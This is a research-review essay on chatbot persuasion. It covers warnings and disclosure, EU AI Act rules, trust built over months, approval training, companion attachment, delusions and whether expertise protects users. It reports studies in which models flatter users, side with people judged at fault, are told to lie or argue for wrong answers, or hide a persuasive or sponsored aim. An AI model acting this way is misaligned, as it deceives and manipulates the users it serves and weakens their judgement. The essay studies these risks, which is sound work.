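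To find out whether warnings improve discernment, researchers would have to test them on both accurate and misleading chatbots. A useful warning would reduce the misleading chatbot's effect more. Neither paper includes that comparison, and the evidence from DiGiuseppe and Robison is discouraging. Among people who strongly held an economic misconception, 34.4% reversed their view when the chatbot corrected it without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning about political bias.

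### When warnings make little difference

In the conspiracy experiment in "Just the Facts", announcing beforehand that the AI would try to change people's minds reduced the fall in belief only from 10.9 points to 9.1. This seems to contradict the later results, but the experiment was too small to show that it does. If it could reliably detect only differences of about 6.5 points, the margin of error on the comparison was roughly

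6.5 × 1.96 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 4.6 points

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors, and a 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors. The announcement could therefore have reduced the effect by as much as 6.4 points, which is more than the reduction of about 5.5 points that would have halved it.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller reduction. Someone who describes a conspiracy theory and immediately gets a rebuttal can easily tell, without a notice, that the AI is trying to change their mind. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research in which disclosure added little when the intent was already obvious. Obvious intent can't be the whole explanation, because people in their own experiment who saw no notice also tended to agree that the chatbot was trying to influence them.

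The announcement may also have sounded harmless, because an AI that openly tries to change someone's mind could have good evidence. The later warnings, by contrast, mentioned manipulation, one-sided information or a hidden goal. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings also weakened factual corrections, so people can be suspicious of a chatbot's motives even when it corrects facts.

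The sponsored e-books are a clearer exception. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain titles and marked those titles "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of chatbot users given neither the warning nor the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. On the ordinary search page, 22.4% chose one, so the chatbot's advantage over search fell from 38.8 percentage points to 33.1, or by about 15%. The published standard errors imply that the true reduction was probably no more than a third, so this experiment does rule out a halving.

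Many of these readers seem not to have connected sponsorship with bias. When Salvi and colleagues scored how well people noticed the bias and identified the promoted books, the average score was only 35%, even though the labels were clearly visible. Readers may also have had little reason to resist, since a publisher's payment doesn't make a novel worse. Warnings failed with the slanted writing assistant described earlier, too.

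### Notices outside the laboratory

In the experiments, people saw a prominent notice once. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect may weaken as people get used to seeing such notices. Their estimate for people who recalled the notice gives a rough idea of how much:

average reduction = 8.6 points × share of people who take in the notice

If that share fell to 30%, the average reduction would be only about 2.6 points. "Sponsored" labels may already have this problem, since online shoppers see them constantly.

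A notice about intent also depends on the operator's honesty. The card in the British experiment was accurate because the researchers had written the chatbot's instructions. A real campaign could give its chatbot the same instructions and describe its purpose as "informing voters". An honest notice would halve the campaign's effect, and lying would avoid most or all of that loss. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

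Partial compliance could help dishonest operators. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes earlier research in which labelling only some false news as false made people more likely to believe the rest. Similarly, if honest campaigns put notices on their chatbots, people may assume that a chatbot without one is neutral. A general warning from a school or newspaper wouldn't rely on the operator, but people might forget it before they talk to a chatbot.

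Warnings could also make honest persuasion less effective, for example when a health service tells people that its chatbot is meant to change their minds about vaccine myths. Their effect on trust in AI in general seems to depend on the warning. Orchinik and Rand's warnings lowered trust by 0.8 points out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance, and their experiments were large enough to rule out a fall of much more than 2 points. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about ChatGPT's political bias slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots and made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

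Disclosure can also damage the reputation of whoever runs the chatbot. In the British experiment, people who learned the chatbot's aim considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Earlier in 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch studied such reactions in experiments with 1,800 people in each of two countries. Participants read about a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about and wanted to contact people like them. The campaign would use either a human or a chatbot, either to inform or to persuade. The table gives the differences in ratings on seven-point scales.

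| Rating | Persuading instead of informing | Chatbot instead of human |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to personal freedom | US +0.87, UK +0.79 | US +0.19, UK +0.27 |
| Acceptability | US −0.50, UK −0.57 | US −0.58, UK −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation | US +0.38, UK +0.40 | US +0.55, UK +0.48 |

People felt more threatened by the attempt to persuade them than by the chatbot, but the chatbot did more harm to the organisation's reputation. Even so, the organisation's use of a chatbot didn't make them significantly less willing to take part. Participants were judging a description of a conversation, so people may react differently after a pleasant and informative chat. The results do suggest that being open about a persuasive chatbot could harm a campaign, and that campaigns therefore have a motive to hide the chatbot's purpose.

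### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates both disclosure and manipulation. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. It also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and visible labels on deepfakes and on public-facing AI-generated text that no human has reviewed (Tridwip, 2026, *EU introduces world's first AI law*). According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

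Article 50 therefore requires chatbots that people already recognise as chatbots to carry the kind of notice that made no difference in the British experiment. The duty is more useful when software could pass for a person. For example, in the vaccine study by Ballot and colleagues, the chatbot changed beliefs more when people thought it was human. But Article 50 doesn't require a company to disclose that it has told its chatbot to persuade people.

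Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

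A chatbot that hides its sponsor to sell a novel would probably not cause enough harm to fall under the ban. A campaign chatbot that hides its aim is a harder case, because the concealment is deceptive even if nearly all its claims are accurate. Regulators would have to show that the concealment impaired voters' decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. Experiments like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's could help assess impairment, since they measure how much less people change their views once they know the aim.

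The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the changes do not affect persuasion. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, reports two new paragraphs in Article 5. FEDIL says the new prohibition covers systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. The amendment also changed a deadline in Article 50. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start adding machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

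Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's separate regulation on political advertising is a better model for persuasive chatbots. It requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. A campaign that uses personal data to target an advertisement must also explain its main criteria for choosing the recipients. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but a similar rule could require operators to disclose whom their chatbot speaks for and what they have told it to achieve.

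## What happens when people come to trust the software over months?

In the experiments on warnings, people learned a fact about a chatbot they had just started using. In ordinary life, people judge an adviser largely by how earlier advice turned out. Someone who has been getting good recipes and spreadsheet formulas from the same chatbot for months may therefore dismiss a notice about its aims.

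### What a good record on small matters shows

A user's record of a chatbot consists mostly of answers she could check, and those tend to be about small things. Suppose she thinks a new chatbot could be one of three kinds. One is careless and gets checkable questions right 60% of the time, while the other two get them right 95% of the time. She asks the chatbot 20 such questions, and it answers all of them correctly.

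| Kind of chatbot | Her estimate at first | After 20 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and informed about everything | 50% | 71% |
| Accurate on small matters, slanted on contested ones | 20% | 29% |
| Careless about everything | 30% | under 0.01% |

The answers almost rule out the careless chatbot. They don't help her tell the honest one from the slanted one, because both are equally good at recipes, and the odds between those two would still be 5 to 2 after 2,000 correct answers. Her trust on a contested question should therefore rise to 71% and no further. If she judges the chatbot by its recipes on every subject and puts her trust at 95%, she will believe its claims too strongly. In the earlier example of the quietest vacuum cleaner, its claim would raise her belief from 30% to 73%, when the correct figure is 53%.

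People may well make the mistake of trusting a chatbot on one subject because it was reliable on another, since judging a source afresh for each subject takes effort. With human advisers this is often reasonable, because someone careful about small things is often careful about large ones. Whether people come to trust chatbots in this way is still a guess, because researchers who have followed users for weeks have mostly measured attachment and loneliness.

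Trust can also grow without any record of accuracy. When a friend confides in someone, she takes a risk, which is evidence that she cares. A chatbot risks nothing by confiding, but the user may still feel that she is talking to a friend, and so may not think to ask who pays for the chatbot.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Chatbots learn to agree with users partly from people's ratings. Developers ask people which of several answers they prefer, then adjust the model to write more answers of that kind. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite research in which such ratings could favour answers that agreed with the user even when they were no more truthful. Even if raters choose the agreeable answer only 55 times out of 100, each round of training pushes the model towards agreement on average, and after many rounds the model can come to agree routinely.

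Developers also tend to collect these ratings too early. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that the ratings usually come from single conversations. In their four-week trial, people found warm versions of a model 11 points out of 100 more engaging than cold versions in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer who relied on the first conversation would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the warmth.

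Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that across 11 leading models, AI endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

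Companies can correct sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 for being too sycophantic, according to a BBC report cited by Cheng and colleagues. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more flattery over time.

### What flattering answers do to people's judgement

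In the most realistic of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The AI either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Compared with people whose AI disapproved, those whose AI endorsed their actions rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again.

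Some participants described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. They mistook agreement for impartiality, so they were still judging the source, but wrongly. In a related experiment with invented conflicts, flattery affected people more if they thought the adviser was objective. It made no difference whether the researchers said the advice came from a person or an AI, although people trusted the supposed person more.

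The size of these effects is harder to interpret because Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral version. Part of the gap could come from the disapproving AI making people doubt themselves, which may have been good for them but isn't an effect of flattery.

Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, including an ordinary one. In separate tests, the researchers repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time under this pressure, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. But participants rated this version less trustworthy than the ordinary one, and less respectful and satisfying than all the others.

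The study found no detectable difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions, though with about 50 people per version it could easily have missed a moderate one. People who talked to the accurate version were more likely than those who talked to the ordinary one to end up less confident. The flattering versions earned no more trust than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with people so often.

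Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the best evidence against the fear that flattery pushes people to extremes. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, and then some of them chatted with an AI. The ordinary AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite.

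This is probably because a flattering answer can still contain something the person hadn't thought of. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary AI made people slightly more accurate. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, the two sides converged less, but they were still no further apart than people who hadn't used AI. People also found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable.

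These results are consistent with each other if flattery does most harm when the chatbot has only the user's account to go on. A chatbot discussing an investment problem can mention relevant facts even while politely agreeing with the user. If the user describes a quarrel with a sister, though, the missing facts are mostly the sister's side of the story. Cheng and colleagues found that their flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective.

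### Weeks of conversation

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of AI flattery over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day.

People who used the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. This supports the suspicion that disapproval accounts for part of Cheng and colleagues' result. Certainty did not grow over the three weeks, but people increasingly felt that the AI understood them, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice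 as to ask close friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with others.

Kirk and colleagues varied warmth rather than agreement. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

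| Outcome | Difference with a warm model |
|---|---|
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Relying on the AI, for example by acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |

Warmth therefore made people slightly more willing to act on advice they didn't find any more helpful. The subject of the conversations mattered more. After one week, people who discussed emotional matters relied on the AI about 7 points more than those who discussed politics, and after four weeks they relied on it 10 points more. Giving the model a memory of past conversations made little difference to most outcomes. People liked moderately warm models more than the warmest ones, and became more attached to them.

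The warm models had no detectable effect on emotional health or loneliness. Other trials of AI companions have had similarly modest results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

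Loneliness also tends to fall during such studies whatever people do, so a control group is essential. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, but over the week loneliness also fell in the control group. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly, but everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Those who chose to use it for longer were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but the direction of cause is unclear there too.

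Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also met more people in person. The drop in loneliness was larger among people with older accounts. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues instead.

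Contact with other people matters for people's defences against influence as well as their happiness. A colleague who hears a strange claim may say that it sounds wrong, and someone who asks only the chatbot loses that check. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that heavier users spent less time with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and users chose how much to use the service, so heavier use may not have caused the difference.

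### Do their beliefs change?

Very little is known about how months of ordinary chatbot use affect what people believe. Even the month-long trials involved only a few hours of conversation. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over 28 days. The essay that compared an AI companion to a charismatic spouse was about much heavier use.

The clearest change in belief over this period concerns AI itself. After four weeks, people who had talked to Kirk and colleagues' warm models scored about 5 points higher out of 100 on agreement that AI is really conscious than people who had talked to the cold ones. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was less than 1 point and could have been due to chance. Repetition seems to have mattered, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people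 to one conversation or many. A model that describes its own feelings would also be unusually persuasive about whether AI is conscious.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset collected in Italy, in which 770 adults each had four weekly conversations with the same model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. They rated their trust in LLMs before each conversation, and afterwards reported how far their opinion had changed and how firmly they still held their original arguments. Researchers can therefore use the data to see whether people whose trust grows also change their minds more.

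The study by Carrillo and colleagues can't easily show that trust causes the change, since people may come to trust a chatbot because it has persuaded them. The paper describes no control group, and complete data were available for only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered. Those who found the chatbot tiresome or untrustworthy may have been the most likely to leave. The setting also differed from ordinary use, because the website encouraged people to challenge the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in their arguments.

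The effects of a single conversation are a poor guide to the effects of repeated ones. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people who talked to a chatbot judged certain acts more harshly, and still did so two weeks later. The published statistics imply that only about 26 people took part in that comparison. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, the effect of one conversation didn't last, and the researchers suggest that lasting change may need repeated exposure. The chatbot described earlier, which argued covertly over eight weeks, hardly changed opinions, but it could argue only when its topic came up.

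Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that researchers have concentrated on manipulation they can see within one session, while persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect. To test whether trust earned through earlier help makes a chatbot more persuasive later, researchers could give half the participants a month of accurate help from it on everyday matters, then have it argue the same contested claim to everyone. If the trust carries over, participants who had already used the chatbot should shift their views further towards the claim.

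### Reports of reinforced delusions

The most alarming accounts of long-term use concern people who developed delusions, or became surer of them, while talking to a chatbot for weeks or months. Mitchell and colleagues cite documented cases in which long interactions led people to do real harm in their lives, and Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits after the deaths of young users. A chatbot could plausibly contribute because, when someone says he is receiving secret messages, a sycophantic chatbot may agree and help him work out what they mean, while friends and relatives would usually argue with him.

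Case reports can show that this sequence of events occurs and what the conversations were like, but not how common it is, because doctors and journalists write about the people for whom something went wrong. They are also weak evidence that the software caused the crisis. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. If 3 in 10,000 of them had a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unconnected with software, that would be about 270,000 people, many of whom would discuss their new beliefs with the chatbot. Someone whose delusion is already developing may also start using the chatbot far more, so that heavy use comes before the crisis without causing it.

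A company can estimate how common a problem is by counting troubling conversations across all its users, but it would normally have to rely on software to find them. When a condition is rare, even good software raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 users in a million show signs of a delusion, and the software detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag about 1,090 people, and only about 8% of them would be real cases. The count would also include people who were ill before they used a chatbot, and miss those who never typed anything strange.

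To establish a cause, a company could give a less sycophantic model to a random half of its users and compare how many people in each half became ill. If the usual model raised the rate from 3 to 3.3 in 10,000 a year, the rule of thumb used earlier for testing messages gives

16 × 0.000315 ÷ 0.00003² ≈ 5.6 million people in each half

Only a few companies have that many users, and they would also need to find out who had become ill, which they can't reliably do from the conversations alone.

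## Do intelligence, education and expertise protect people?

Education may go with several different advantages against a slanted chatbot, though people tend to picture the victims of scams and propaganda as gullible and badly educated. A shopper with a physics degree may be intelligent or willing to think hard, or she may know about motors and filters, or about how chatbots produce their answers. These advantages often don't go together. A judge can be very intelligent and know nothing about vacuum cleaners. Someone who repairs them would spot a false claim about suction, but may not know that a chatbot can invent a test report.

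### An assistant that was always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an assistant's record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size would be smoother. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students. In the first two, they got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

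They then discussed five of the questions by text with an LLM, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer and permission to lie. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The table shows how many switched to the LLM's answer in the fifth conversation.

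| Fifth question | Saw correct answers? | Switched after the assistant had been right four times | Switched after it had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had right and were sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they had right and were sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers learned to distrust a bad assistant, though not completely. When they were unsure, 61% still followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. About 40% would have switched by chance, because they had so little confidence in their own answers. When people didn't see the correct answers, four wrong answers did not reduce their trust in the assistant. The difference between 38% and 48% in the last row could be due to chance.

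People noticed some of the errors. In the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with people who got no feedback, it persuaded them in 81% of the early conversations if its answer was true and 48% if it was false. But by the fifth conversation, they were no warier of the assistant that was always wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Even those who learned that it had been wrong every time thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

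The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone saw the correct answers. When people disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded them 83% of the time and human advisers 50%. By the last conversation, a GPT-5 adviser with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been wrong half the time persuaded 55%. A good record hardly helped the human advisers (51% against 45%), perhaps because many of them couldn't explain why their answer was right. People seem to begin with high trust in an LLM and lose it when they see it fail, rather than building it gradually.

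The participants had no money at stake, and conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average, so people might be more careful when choosing a mortgage.

### Expertise and the willingness to think

Participants in these experiments also rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher were more confident and slightly more accurate, but they were no harder to persuade in any of the three subjects and, if anything, slightly easier on probability.

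This is weaker evidence against expertise than it sounds, because only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". The ratings also measured very little knowledge. Each unit of self-rated expertise raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.07, which for someone who gets half the questions right means

0.07 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.018, or about 2 percentage points

Getting two more answers right in a hundred would hardly help anyone catch an LLM in a false argument. The experiment shows that students who think they are good at physics are as persuadable as those who don't, but it can't show that the same is true of physicists.

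Knowing the answer to the particular question did help. An LLM could talk an estimated 82% of people out of a right answer if they were 50% confident in it, but only 60% if they were 90% confident. Confidence made less difference for people who started with a wrong answer (83% at 50% confidence and 77% at 90%). But people couldn't tell which of their confident answers were right. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

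Other studies also suggest that knowing the subject gives some protection. In the experiments on biased search results, the rankings influenced people who knew the candidates well about half as much as people who didn't. In the contest with debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew the issue.

Need for cognition, the disposition to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, predicted resistance, but self-rated expertise did not. Jones and colleagues measured it with three statements, such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much." For each standard deviation higher that people scored, the assistant was 3.9 percentage points less likely to persuade them. Someone one standard deviation above average was therefore about 8 points less likely to be persuaded than someone one standard deviation below. By comparison, in the third experiment, seeing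 the correct answers cut the share of people persuaded by the always-wrong assistant from 48% to 21%.

The researchers tested ten traits. After they corrected for the number of tests, the link between need for cognition and switching answers narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, though the link with changes in confidence passed it. The analysis adjusted for whether the assistant was telling the truth, but did not test whether thoughtful people were better at telling true advice from false. They may simply have been more stubborn, which would protect them from a lying assistant but make an honest one less useful.

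### Intellectual humility and discernment

Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, compared accurate and false messages. They asked 99 Polish students about their health beliefs to measure intellectual humility, which is people's awareness that their own views may be wrong. Each student then read one of three conversations, all written by GPT-4 in a similar style, in which an AI gave advice about exercise and mental health.

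| Conversation | Average credibility, from 1 to 7 | Correlation between humility and credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.30 | −0.04 |
| Moderately pseudoscientific, such as exercise "detoxifies the brain" | 3.73 | −0.39 |
| Strongly pseudoscientific, such as muscles whose electromagnetic fields realign nerves | 3.36 | −0.46 |

Humbler students were more discerning, finding the pseudoscience less credible without being more doubtful about the accurate advice. Realising that the conversation involved an AI made no difference to how credible students found it.

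However, each group had only 33 students, and the correlation of −0.46 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to −0.69. The correlations for the accurate and the strongly pseudoscientific conversations were not significantly different. The difference became significant only when Rządeczka and colleagues combined the two pseudoscientific groups. They also did not measure how much science the students knew. Studying biology might make people both humbler about their health beliefs and quicker to recognise nonsense about muscles, in which case humility itself would do little to protect them.

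The students were also judging a conversation they had not taken part in. People who readily admit they may be wrong could be easier for a confident chatbot to persuade when they talk to it themselves, but this study did not test that.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Professionals are a better test of expertise than students who rate themselves. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 46 physicians in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience since finishing their specialist training. Each physician answered 16 questions about skin conditions. After each answer, they saw an LLM's answer with cited medical sources, judged whether any of the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer.

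The LLM helped overall. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers while giving up 23 right ones. But the benefit depended on their being able to tell when the LLM was wrong, and its citations made that harder:

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched from a wrong answer when the LLM was right | Gave up a right answer when the LLM was wrong |
|---|---|---|
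| At least one supported the LLM | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When no citation seemed to support the LLM's advice, physicians were about four times as likely to follow good advice as bad. When a citation did seem to support it, they followed both at nearly the same rate, and their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. They had still read the sources, but mistook a loosely relevant one for proof.

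The last column rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't randomly assign good and bad citations. A physician who was already starting to agree with the LLM's answer may have judged its sources more favourably, so the figures may overstate how much the citations persuaded physicians.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance on average, but in about 7% of assessments, an expert who had been right alone accepted a wrong suggestion. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

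Such percentages can make experts look safer than they are, because most assessments give them no chance to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. In the dermatology study, physicians did this in only 3% of all 736 decisions, but in 35% of the cases where they had been right and the LLM was wrong. If the software becomes more accurate, the 3% figure will fall even if physicians get no better at catching its errors.

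The pathologists gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. For example, an expert who first said 40% and moved to 50% after the AI said 60% would be weighting the two equally. Equal weighting is sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good, but it becomes a problem when the AI is badly wrong. Time pressure made the experts rely on the AI more. They didn't accept wrong suggestions more often, but their final answers were further from the truth when they accepted one.

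Pathologists who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. That is some evidence that expertise protects people, but relying less on software isn't always an improvement. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support than novices, though results varied. It also found that clinicians could trust wrong suggestions too much when the AI gave reasons for them.

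### Does it help to know how AI works?

People who know that an LLM writes just as fluently when it is wrong should be less impressed by its fluency. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could look at ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

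Those with the flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning. The share of cases in which their first choice of diagnosis was right was 76%, compared with 90% in the other group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those doctors, and only the three altered cases, the loss where bad advice actually reached someone was much larger:

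14 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7) = 40 percentage points

The doctors in the comparison group received correct recommendations, which probably raised their scores, so some of that loss comes from the other doctors' lack of good advice rather than from harm done by bad advice.

The trial shows that trained doctors can still follow bad advice, but because all of them had taken the course, it can't show whether they did better than untrained doctors would have. Some evidence suggests that knowing about LLMs' weaknesses helps if people have it in mind at the right moment. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a short warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate roughly halved the LLMs' influence, but people read it just before the conversation.

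Technical knowledge may protect people even less from becoming attached to a chatbot. In a 2023 online post, a software developer with more than ten years' experience and a long-standing interest in AI safety described falling in love with a chatbot character over several days. He knew how language models work, and had thought that the Google engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient must have lost his mind. He had set up the character as an ideal girlfriend, expecting something silly, and was won over when it answered his sarcasm with wit.

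He always knew he was talking to software, but he found reasons why it didn't matter. He decided that human personalities are also only stories that brains tell themselves, so the character was as real as he was. He began planning to recreate it on a better system with a longer memory. Its influence on him ended when he restarted the conversation and the character behaved differently, cheerfully explaining how it manipulated people.

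This case shows that knowing how a language model works doesn't make attachment impossible. It isn't evidence of how often developers become attached, or whether they do so more or less than other people, because those who chatted for a week and felt nothing had little reason to post about it. The developer had also gone looking for a romantic character and excused its mistakes, so he was partly a willing participant. He recovered within days, helped by a test in which the character failed to factor a four-digit number.

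### Intelligence and the defence of existing beliefs

There is little direct evidence on whether intelligent people are better at resisting chatbots. For persuasion by other people, a meta-analysis by Rhodes and Wood (1992) found that less intelligent people were generally easier to influence. But intelligence could also help someone defend a mistaken belief.

The best-known evidence for this is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), in which Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results to interpret. In one version, the table was about a skin cream:

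| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The participants saw only the four counts. The largest, 223, makes the cream seem to work, and people have to calculate the proportions to see that patients did better without it. As expected, people who were good with numbers got this right more often. In another version, the same counts described whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. Numerical skill then helped mostly when the right answer suited a person's politics, so numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more about the data than less numerate ones did. Kahan's explanation was that people accept a quick answer they like and do the arithmetic only when they don't.

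Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. Prior knowledge, rather than bias, could also explain the original pattern. People who are good with numbers may have read more about gun control, and someone who has seen many studies can reasonably doubt one table that contradicts them. The idea that clever people are worse at handling unwelcome facts is therefore too uncertain to rely on heavily.

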